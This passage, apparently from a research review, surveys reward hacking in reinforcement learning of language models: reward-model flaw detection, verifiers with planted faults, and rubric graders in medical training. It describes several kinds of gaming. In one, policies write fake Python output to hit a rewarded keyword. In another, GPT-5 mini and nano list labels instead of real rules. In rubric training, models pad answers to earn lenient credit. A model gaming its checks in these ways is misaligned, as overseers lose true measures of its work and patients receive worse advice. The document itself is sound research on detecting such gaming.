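| It cites invented court cases | 33.9% | 98.4% |
| It adds real citations that do not support the point | 46.3% | 95.5% |
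| It leaves out one part of a legal test | 45.7% | 78.6% |
| It reverses who has to prove the case | 87.1% | 100% |
| It removes necessary caveats such as "likely" | 21.4% | 77.1% |
| It answers a related but different question | 44.8% | 90.3% |

Six of the models caught every reversed burden of proof, perhaps because the reversal contradicts legal standards stated elsewhere in the same answer. An omission creates no such contradiction, and no model caught more than 79% of the missing parts of legal tests. Removed caveats were the flaw the models missed most often. Changing "you will probably win" to "you will win" makes a different claim in legal advice, although a reader might take it for a change of tone. One model gave the overconfident answer the higher score in at least three quarters of the pairs.

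A reward model cannot look up court cases, so a low score on invented cases shows that the appearance of authority raises the reward, not that the model overlooked evidence it had. One of the 13 types of flaw, heavier legal jargon, leaves the legal conclusion intact, so it tests style, but the averages mix it with tests of substance. The answers are also imperfectly matched. In an example about a tenant with a mouldy flat, the hacked answer adds doubtful citations but also drops some practical advice, such as attending hearings and seeking legal aid. A reward model could prefer the sound answer for that advice alone.

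The ranking of reward models depends on what a test holds fixed. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a revised version of the 2024 model, had the best average on RewardHackBench, at 84.1%, but *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that it scored only 49.3% on the hard split of RM-Bench. The model detected many flaws when the two answers had similar length and structure, but it did no better than guessing when the wrong answer had the richer style.

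### When only the judge's answer format changes

Researchers can also keep the answer fixed and change how a judge must express its verdict. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma-3-12B two sentences that both describe a boy jumping into a lake. The model rated their similarity 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. Those answers don't necessarily contradict each other, but a developer who counted 3 as a pass would get opposite verdicts on the same sentences.

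To find the cause, Feldhus and colleagues examined the internal computations of five open models on five judging tasks. They ran each model on two prompts that called for different ratings, then copied signals from the first run into the second, one internal connection at a time, to see which connections restored the first rating. In 21 of the 25 model-task combinations, at most 200 connections restored nearly all of the difference. They also traced the connections behind yes-or-no verdicts on the same items. Ratings and yes-or-no verdicts shared a part in the middle and later layers, followed by separate parts that turned the result into a number or a word. Of 17 components they analysed in Gemma-3-12B on a grammar task, three served both formats, nine served only ratings and five served only yes-or-no verdicts.

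On this account, the judgement is fairly stable and the last stage distorts it. Feldhus and colleagues therefore argue that comparisons of judges across formats partly measure the last stage and can underestimate the judgement behind it. The account is less well supported for choosing the better of two answers, the task that matters most here, because the method recovered almost nothing in Gemma-3-12B, although it worked in the other models. A stable judgement can also be consistently wrong, and some judges have accepted responses that contained no answer.

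Published scores may also depend on the set-up. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on RM-Bench, Chen and colleagues report 61.0% and *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports 74.5%, a gap large enough to change the model's place in a ranking. The two papers may have used different versions of the model or different prompts.

### Reward models that ignore style

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually in mathematics, rather than the whole answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two such models, one from Skywork and one from the Qwen family, and found almost no style bias. They had GPT-4o reword, lengthen or shorten solutions, or reorder the words within a step, and checked that the mathematics stayed the same. None of these changes moved the average score by more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A learned reward model can therefore avoid bias towards length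 or polish, at least for mathematical solutions.

The same models were much less consistent when Tiwari and colleagues broke the logic. In one test, they changed the numbers in a question but not in the solution. In one example, a man's workplace was 8 miles away, but the solution still had him walking 3. The average score fell by 0.85 for the Qwen model and by 0.45 for the Skywork model. When they inserted an unfounded assumption into the reasoning, the scores fell by 0.78 for Qwen and 0.15 for Skywork. The Qwen average combines many altered solutions that lost almost their whole score with many others that lost almost nothing.

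Pairing solutions with unrelated questions lowered the average score by only 0.32 for the Qwen model and 0.20 for the Skywork model, even though a solution to a different question should be worthless. The paper's text and its table of averages are inconsistent about which model did worse on this test, so the safest conclusion is that neither was reliable.

Tiwari and colleagues go somewhat too far when they conclude that process reward models detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning. A solution with the wrong numbers is just as fluent, so the fall of 0.85 shows that the Qwen model did compare the solution with the question. Some of the leniency may also be reasonable, since an unnecessary assumption doesn't always make the result wrong. But the experiment shows that a reward model can be almost unaffected by style and still miss serious errors, so a developer who has removed a style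 bias still has to test the model with wrong answers.

### From matched pairs to training

Matched pairs show which differences between answers change a score, but a policy in training generates its own answers, and these may exploit a weakness that none of the pairs tested for. The process reward models passed the style tests, but policies that Tiwari and colleagues trained against two such models earned high scores while solving almost none of the problems they were given.

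Liu, Yao and colleagues tested whether RM-Bench scores are linked to the results of training. They compared four reward models, each trained on a different set of preferences, with the four policies trained on their scores. Policies whose reward models had higher hard scores on general knowledge saw their results fall less when evaluators corrected for length and formatting. The correlation between RM-Bench scores and policy performance in maths, code and safety was 0.55. If there were no real link, a correlation at least that strong would still arise about 7% of the time. For the first RewardBench, the correlation was only 0.21. A higher score on matched pairs is therefore a reason to choose one reward model over another, but it is a poor basis for predicting how a particular training run will turn out, because the correlation comes from only four reward models.

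## Training experiments with checks whose faults are known

A policy learns to produce more of whatever a check wrongly accepts, so the effect of a small fault can grow during training. To measure this growth, researchers need both the faulty check and a correct one for the same task. They train the policy on the faulty check's verdicts and use the correct check only to record how well the policy is really doing.

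### Planted errors in an arithmetic verifier

Egashira and colleagues chose sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can always compute the right answer. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps. In each step the policy wrote four answers to each of 64 new sums, and at first about one answer in five was right. The researchers planted one error at a time in an otherwise correct verifier, then tested the trained models on 500 fresh sums:

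| Error planted in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B, right answers (%) | OLMo3-7B, right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of the right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects right answers that contain a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
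| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo finished 13.5 points short when the verifier rejected half of its right answers. Rejections based on format also delayed learning, as the policy first stopped using the formula marker and then improved as usual. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

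Training plateaued when the verifier accepted near misses. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, which left almost no differences in reward to learn from. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range of accepted errors, so that the only wrong answers accepted were slightly too high in one version and slightly too low in the other. These verifiers made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the policies ended up worse, probably because the reward now pushed them in one direction. A verifier's error rate before training therefore poorly predicted how much it would harm the policy.

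### Why "Certainly" caused a plateau and "python" a collapse

Both keywords earned the same reward, but the policy behaved differently with each. When it began an answer with "Certainly", it usually went on to work through the sum. To use the word "python", it wrote a short program that it had no way to run, then made up the output. In one example it gave −33.05 for a sum whose answer is 79.637.

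Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t, which is the word or phrase that the verifier wrongly rewards:

C(t) = the average of A*(y) over all answers y that contain t.

A*(y) is the advantage the answer would have under a correct verifier. It equals the answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. A word that appears in both right answers and one wrong answer then has a conditional advantage of (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about +0.33, while a word that appears in one right answer and both wrong ones has about −0.33.

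To test the idea, the researchers trained 51 copies of OLMo, each with a different three-word trigger. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Right answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

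Rewarding a common phrase that tended to accompany wrong answers caused a collapse. The policy rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions instead of solving the sum. A rarer phrase that also tended to accompany wrong answers disappeared before it could do harm, because right answers without it also earned reward. Phrases that accompanied right answers spread whether or not they were common, and training stalled once almost every answer contained them.

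The policy must also be able to find the trigger and be rewarded for using it often enough to learn to exploit the fault. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen never wrote "python", so the fault had no effect on it. When the "python" rule applied only half the time, the two base models did not exploit it either. Developers cannot easily use conditional advantage as a warning, because calculating it requires correct verdicts and some idea of which trigger to look for.

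### A list of labels in place of a rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied a fault that models can exploit without any special keyword. Each task describes some trains, states which of them go east, and asks the model for a general rule that explains the directions. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. A model can also answer "train0 goes east, train1 goes west", which only repeats the question. A verifier that compares predicted directions with the given ones accepts both answers.

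To separate them, Helff and colleagues apply the same answer to a renamed copy of the task. The trains are now t1 and t2, but t1 still has the red car and still goes east. The rule about red cars works on the copy, while the list fails because it has no entry for t1 or t2. They call this *isomorphic verification* because the two tasks have the same logical structure, and they count an answer as a shortcut if it passes on the original and fails on the copy. The method catches only answers that depend on names. A model could still describe every eastbound train car by car and join the descriptions with "or", which would pass both versions without being a useful rule.

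The benchmark has 1,000 tasks, 250 at each of four levels of difficulty:

| Model | Shortcuts: basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard tasks solved with a real rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
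| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |

More than nine in ten shortcuts occurred in the harder half of the benchmark. In the most striking case, GPT-5 nano found a real rule for only 3% of the hard tasks but would have scored above 75% with the verifier that checks only directions.

GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts when it spent more effort on reasoning. Helff and colleagues suggest that models may use the extra computation to find and exploit weaknesses in the verifier. GPT-5 mini's shortcuts on hard tasks rose from 0 to 59, but the number of hard tasks it solved properly also rose, from about 20 to about 110. Some shortcuts had the form of a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has car0_1 or car1_1", and so on through the list. Helff and colleagues interpret this as pressure to conceal the exploit, but a model might also write this way because the task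 asks for a rule.

None of the models trained without RLVR, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, took a shortcut. This comparison is suggestive at best, because Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR also took no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which was trained with RLVR for longer than OLMo-3, took 13 shortcuts.

A training experiment gives stronger evidence that the verifier is responsible. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, changing only the verifier. In the run with the faulty verifier, scores on the original tasks and their renamed twins rose together until about step 250. After that, the reward kept climbing while the score on the twins levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the other run, where the reward came from the renamed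 twins, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

### Policies trained against process reward models

Tiwari and colleagues tested process reward models on matched pairs. They also trained a small Qwen model using a process reward model as the only source of reward, on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition.

During training with a Skywork reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. The policy had learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. Tiwari and colleagues then reworded its solutions to a new set of problems without changing the mathematics, and the average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model's average was 0.246, so about 43% of the gain had come from style. The remaining 57% does not show that the mathematics improved, since nearly all the answers were still wrong. In the matched-pair tests, rewording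 had lowered the average score from a larger Skywork model by only 0.02. The difference in model size may partly explain the smaller drop, but the policy may also have found stylistic features that ordinary solutions rarely contain.

With a Qwen reward model, the reward reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This reward model checks for wrong steps and bases its score on the worst one, so a sentence that makes no mathematical claim gets full marks. The competition problems were very hard for such a small policy model, which might have made little progress even with a perfect verifier, but a perfect verifier would not have rewarded that sentence.

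### A leaky test suite that did little measurable harm

Faults in real software tests had a much smaller effect in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. Its author, Chuyifei Zhang, preregistered the main predictions and analyses before collecting the data. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python tasks, using one of two sets of tests for the reward. The original set has about three tests per task and accepts some wrong programs, while the stricter set has about 105 per task. Zhang kept everything else the same and ran each version five times for 400 steps.

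Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the stricter ones. Zhang scored both groups of policies on new tasks using the stricter tests, and the policies trained on the original tests did only 0.20 points worse. The true difference was below 0.75 points with 95% confidence. The higher reward was therefore mostly measurement error.

A likely reason is that the accepted errors differed from task to task, so the policy had no single trick to learn. In the most common case of wrongly accepted output, all 55 faulty programs that Zhang confirmed were different. Untrained models already produced the typical wrong outputs in 9 of the 11 recurring cases examined. Before training, Zhang had sampled 16 programs per task to identify tasks with weak original tests. During training, 45.9% of the accepted programs on those tasks failed the stricter tests, against 2.1% elsewhere.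 Runs of 800 steps with two other models showed no growth in this share, though for one model the experiment could easily have missed a moderate rise.

The result is less reassuring than it appears, because neither version of training improved the model much. Scores on new tasks of the same kind rose by only 2.3 to 2.9 points. Zhang had preregistered 1.5 points as the limit for a harmless difference, which is more than half of that improvement. A leak might do more harm in a longer run that taught the model more.

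### How much random error training tolerates

Experiments with random errors have also found modest losses. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B to write short programs and sometimes inverted the test results for every answer to a question at once. When they did this 20% of the time, the average score stayed within one point of the 89.0% that the model reached with correct results. At 30% it was about two points lower, and at 40% and above it dropped substantially. There were only 90 test problems and a few runs per setting, so the loss at 20% could plausibly have been as large as 2.9 points.

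Training still works despite these inversions because GRPO compares answers within a group. Suppose a right answer has a reward 0.75 above the group's average. If all the results in the group are inverted, its reward is 0.75 below average. With inversions in 20% of cases, the right answer averages 0.8 × 0.75 − 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.45 above average, so the signal is weaker but still favors the right answer. The inversions are also redrawn each time the question comes up, so no particular wrong answer benefits for long.

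Errors that affect individual answers can change the ranking within a group, and they did more damage. At a rate of 10%, they lowered the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%, although Plesner and colleagues ran this version only twice. Gupta and Joshi also describe large differences between models. In one study, a Qwen model trained with inverted rewards on 40% of the questions scored 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. A Llama model in the same study collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were inverted.

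The results changed when Plesner and colleagues replaced the software tests with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it was 70.4%, after which the policy got worse while the judge's reward kept rising. These were single runs, and they do not show which of the small judge's errors harmed training. They suggest that training that tolerates random errors may not tolerate a real judge's errors.

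### Rewards with little or no information

In 2025, researchers found that some models improved on benchmarks even when trained with rewards unrelated to correctness. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from training with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. Random rewards have a J of zero, so the theory of random errors predicts no systematic change. Other experiments rewarded format alone, so the verifier checked only form.

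Part of the explanation is that the model could already do better than its first score suggested. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had scored badly because of the template around each question. Much of the gain from training only brought it back to the score it got without the template. Random sampling can also hide ability. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the Qwen model, before training, got 20.6% of sums right at the usual setting and 53.3% when it chose its words less randomly. Training that only makes a model more consistent could therefore raise its score.

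The benchmark was another problem, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B had evidently seen many of its questions before. Gupta and Joshi report that when the model was shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete the text of 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same pattern in the newer Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo-2. On LiveMathBench, which the Qwen model had not memorised, random rewards made little difference. It improved on the same few questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random, so it may only have learned to present its answers in the expected form.

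Memorised benchmarks cannot explain every case. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), random and format-only rewards helped a Llama model on two types of logic-puzzle task but not on others. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports large gains for OLMo-2 in some runs even when the training "questions" were random tokens inside a mathematics template. In one run, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 19.0% at step 100 to 68.5% at step 500. Without the template, scores stayed close to where they started. The gains varied greatly between runs, and further training sometimes undid them.

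One policy in those runs, trained on unrelated general-knowledge questions, got 86.5% of the mathematics questions right when the grader accepted the answer anywhere in the text. It scored zero with a strict grader because it never wrote the required marker before its answer.

Researchers still disagree about how random rewards produce such gains. One proposed cause is clipping, a limit on how far a single update can change an answer's probability, which may favour what the model already tends to do. Whatever the cause, a higher benchmark score is weak evidence that a reward measured correctness. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend that researchers also train with random and format-only rewards, and report how much better the real reward does.

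### How the results fit together

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) produced several of these outcomes with one model and one task. The model, which had 4 billion parameters, had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action by an AI agent. Ten facts, such as the tool and the user's role, describe each case, and a program can work out exactly which of them determined the decision. The true score is highest for an explanation that cites all of those deciding facts and no others. Before training, the model's true score was 0.731.

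| What the verifier rewarded | True score after 150 steps |
|---|---|
| Exactly the deciding facts | 0.838 and 0.905 (two runs) |
| Enough facts to settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 (two runs) |
| Only the correct word, "allow" or "block" | 0.714 |
| The deciding facts, with 5% random error per fact | 0.821 |
| The deciding facts, with 15% random error per fact | 0.678 and 0.648 (two runs) |
| The deciding facts under an outdated rule set | 0.875 and 0.840 (two runs) |
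| The deciding facts, as identified by a language model | 0.865 |

The verifier that checked only for enough facts did not penalize irrelevant ones, so the policy padded its explanations. In one example from late in training, the policy cited eight facts when three had decided the case. In the first of two runs, this verifier gave the final explanations a score of 0.940, while their true score was 0.667. The verifier that checked only the decision word gave almost every answer full marks from the start, so the policy had no learning signal in 137 of 150 steps.

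The outdated rule set gave many explanations the wrong score but usually put them in the right order, and it did no clear harm. GRPO learns from comparisons between answers, so mistakes about which answer is better matter more than mistakes about how good they all are. This also helps explain why random error looks mild in some studies and serious in others. Inverting a whole group's results still separates the right answers from the wrong ones, whereas a 15% error rate on each of ten facts affects about 80% of explanations and scrambles their order.

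Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the test of the padding fault in ten runs with different software and models. The fault lowered the true score every time, but only by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment. They could not explain the difference, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

The experiments suggest that a fault does the most harm when one easily learned behaviour earns undeserved reward on many questions and displaces the behaviour that produces right answers. The "python" answers and the empty sentence about solving the problem both did this. "Certainly" earned reward just as widely but did not displace correct working, so learning stalled without collapsing. The wrong programs in the leaky test suite were specific to their tasks, and random errors did not reward any particular behaviour.

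Most of these policies had between 1 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models, although Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern in a 32-billion-parameter model. Sums, toy trains and access rules are artificial tasks, chosen because a program can determine the truth exactly, and the planted errors were simpler than the overlapping faults of a real verifier. The shortcuts by GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano show that commercial models can behave similarly, but outside researchers cannot trace that behaviour to a particular check without access to the models' training.

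## Training experiments with rubric graders

No program can reliably check most medical advice or scientific explanations the way one could check sums and toy trains, so developers often train models with rubrics instead. Researchers studying this training have no perfect check to compare it with, so they rely on stronger judges or on judges that do not see the rubric.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

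The judge's verdict on each criterion is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of weights.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a seven-criterion rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. Suppose an answer calculates the 780 correctly and adds only that the dose for the first four hours should follow safe clinical guidelines. A strict judge would fail it on the dose criterion because it gives no initial dose, while a lenient judge would pass it because it discusses the topic.

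| Criterion | Weight | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 5 | Met | Met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | Not met | Met |
| Explains that a partial correction avoids complications | 4 | Not met | Not met |
| Shows the calculation that leads to 780 mEq | 3 | Met | Met |
| Reward | | 8/17 = 0.47 | 13/17 = 0.76 |

A second answer might recommend 150 mEq and explain why, but leave out the calculation. Either judge would give it 9/17, or 0.53. The strict judge would rank this answer above the first, while the lenient judge would rank the first higher, even though its only figure is more than five times the recommended dose. Since GRPO trains the policy on such comparisons, one lenient verdict would push the policy towards the more dangerous answer.

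### Training with a weak and a strong verifier

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often a policy benefits from such verdicts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. Language models wrote the rubrics, which came from *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and averaged more than 30 criteria per medical question.

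In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger but costs more to run. A panel of three leading models of the time (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect the training. On answers from the untrained policy, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of scientific ones, while the strong verifier agreed on 92.1% in both subjects. Most of the weak verifier's errors were false positives, which made up 19.8% of all its verdicts in science.

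Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the verifier now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

A criterion counts as exploited only if all three panel judges reject it. If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 20 and those rejected by all three judges have a total weight of 13, the rate is 65%.

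| Subject | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Between 15% and 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

A high exploitation rate does not by itself prove that the policy is exploiting the verifier. A verifier that sometimes changes its verdict at random also produces new errors, which make up a larger share of new credit once real progress slows. But random changes would not raise the total reward, and under the weak verifier the reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, reached higher panel scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

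Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on HealthBench. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote the benchmark's 48,562 criteria, which cover 5,000 health conversations. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, a judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each, and an answer's score is its total points divided by the highest possible positive total. On a sample of 1,000 conversations, the untrained policy scored 0.214. Training with the weak verifier raised the score to 0.293 at step 200, but it slipped to 0.277 by step 450, still well above the starting point. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that. Mahmoud and colleagues write that the weak run lost 25% of its gain, but the scores they list give about 19%.

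In *Rubric Dropout*, which proposes leaving out random criteria during training, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same divergence under ordinary rubric training. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade answers to separate test questions. On difficult HealthBench questions, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In science, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak. A constant difference in strictness between the judges would not explain why one score fell while the other rose. Claude also cost about 20 times as much, which helps explain why developers train with weaker judges.

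### What the verifiers wrongly credited

To find out how the verifiers failed, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four main runs. Language models described the reason for each error and sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size:

| Verifier's error | Share | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The answer has to mention fever and rash, but mentions only fever |
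| Treats implied content as stated | 34.6% | The answer has to warn against driving, but says only that the drug causes drowsiness |
| Matches the topic or a related idea | 29.4% | The answer has to say that plasma increases more than red cells in pregnancy, but says only that pregnancy affects the blood |

The lenient judge in the bicarbonate example made the third kind of error. The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both verifiers, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect general limits of rubric grading rather than the weaknesses of one model. This is plausible, but the same models described and sorted all the errors, which may have made the errors look more alike.

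Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether judges still give credit when the required content is missing. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever met the criterion while keeping general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted general statements instead, the judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively, so the required content influenced the verdicts, but surprisingly little. In another of their examples, a patient asked how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure, and the rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model only remarked that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge credited it with asking.

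### When the rubric itself is at fault

A verifier that applied every criterion correctly could still reward poor answers if the rubric gave the wrong incentives. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in the medical run with the strong verifier, by comparing answers from before and after training on 500 questions. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions. Without it, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. They also scored several qualities from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

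| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The weighting of the rubrics probably explains this. About 90% of the weight was on criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and less than 9% was on criteria for avoiding errors or other faults. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

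The longer answers also contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed when a policy met more of the criteria for inclusion. The answers seem to have accumulated errors mainly because they made more claims, though an error still matters to a patient who acts on it. A stronger verifier reduced the decline in overall quality but did not prevent it. With the weak verifier, quality as rated by GPT-5.4 fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. With the strong one, it fell by 0.95 and 0.31.

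*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal with Qwen3-4B, using physician-written criteria. After rubric training on medical questions, the model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria for whether an answer gets the key decision right for the user fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever," the model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in the text.

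While Mahmoud and colleagues emphasise what the rubrics left out, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to the weighted sum, in which points for easy criteria can make up for missing the most important one. In the bicarbonate example, the answer without a safe dose still earned 8 of 17 points from the strict judge. The paper measured this incentive before training by editing the model's answers. Naming an item from the rubric without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, whereas deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as harmless rewording changed it.

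Training experiments partly support this explanation. When the researchers kept the criteria word for word but grouped them so that several had to be met together, the policy recovered about a third of its loss on the key decisions. Making its answers 42% shorter recovered almost nothing. The rest of the loss may have several causes, including faults that no criterion mentions.

Useful penalties are hard to write, so adding more may not help. Gunjal and colleagues removed all the criteria about mistakes to avoid from their rubrics, and the trained policy scored 37.2% on HealthBench with or without them. They suggest that the language model that wrote these criteria did not anticipate the mistakes the policy would make.

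### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Developers who cannot afford a panel of strong judges need another way to notice that training has stopped helping. Mahmoud and colleagues propose the *self-internalization gap*, which compares how the policy behaves with and without the rubric in front of it. At each checkpoint, the policy first writes ten answers to each test question with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable those same answers are for the policy when it sees only the question:

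gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric.

If a typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap is the logarithm of 0.40/0.50, or about −0.22. A gap closer to zero means the policy has learned to write the same kind of answer without seeing the rubric as it would write with it.

Those answers make a good target because they are much better by the rubric's standards. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 but never scored the policy's ordinary answers above 0.38. The gap tracked the panel's score in all four runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak verifiers, the gap stopped closing midway through training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak score, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end.

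Moya and colleagues proved that training records alone cannot guarantee that a developer will notice errors the verifier accepts. The gap also depends on the text of the rubric and the policy's ability to follow it, so it cannot show that the rubric is faulty. With the strong verifiers, the gap kept closing until the end of training, although judges without the rubric preferred the original model. The practical benefit was also modest. In the medical runs with the weak verifier, stopping at the highest training reward would have lost between 0.45% and 1.81% of the panel's reward, depending on the size of the policy.

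### How reliable the reference judges are

The results depend on judges that make mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with medical and scientific experts on about 6,400 verdicts, using a score that averages how well a grader recognises met and unmet criteria. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. The strong verifier scored just over 80, within that range, and the weak one scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. So when the strong verifier and the panel disagree, there is little reason to assume that the panel is right, and some of the 15% to 28% exploitation under the strong verifier may be the panel's error.

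The findings on the weak verifier are better supported, because it also agreed less with the experts, and in medicine the HealthBench score fell too. But the experts graded answers by older GPT-4 models against different rubrics, so nobody has confirmed the panel's verdicts on the trained policies' own answers. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and their largest policy, with 32 billion parameters, is small next to leading commercial models.

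The comparison without a rubric has a different weakness. Language models often prefer longer answers, but Mahmoud and colleagues steered the judges toward shorter ones. They asked for a conciseness score and told the judges to rank a short, accurate answer above a long list with several errors. These instructions are reasonable for medicine, but they penalize the style that training had produced. On HealthBench questions, where the trained answers were shorter, the overall quality score fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

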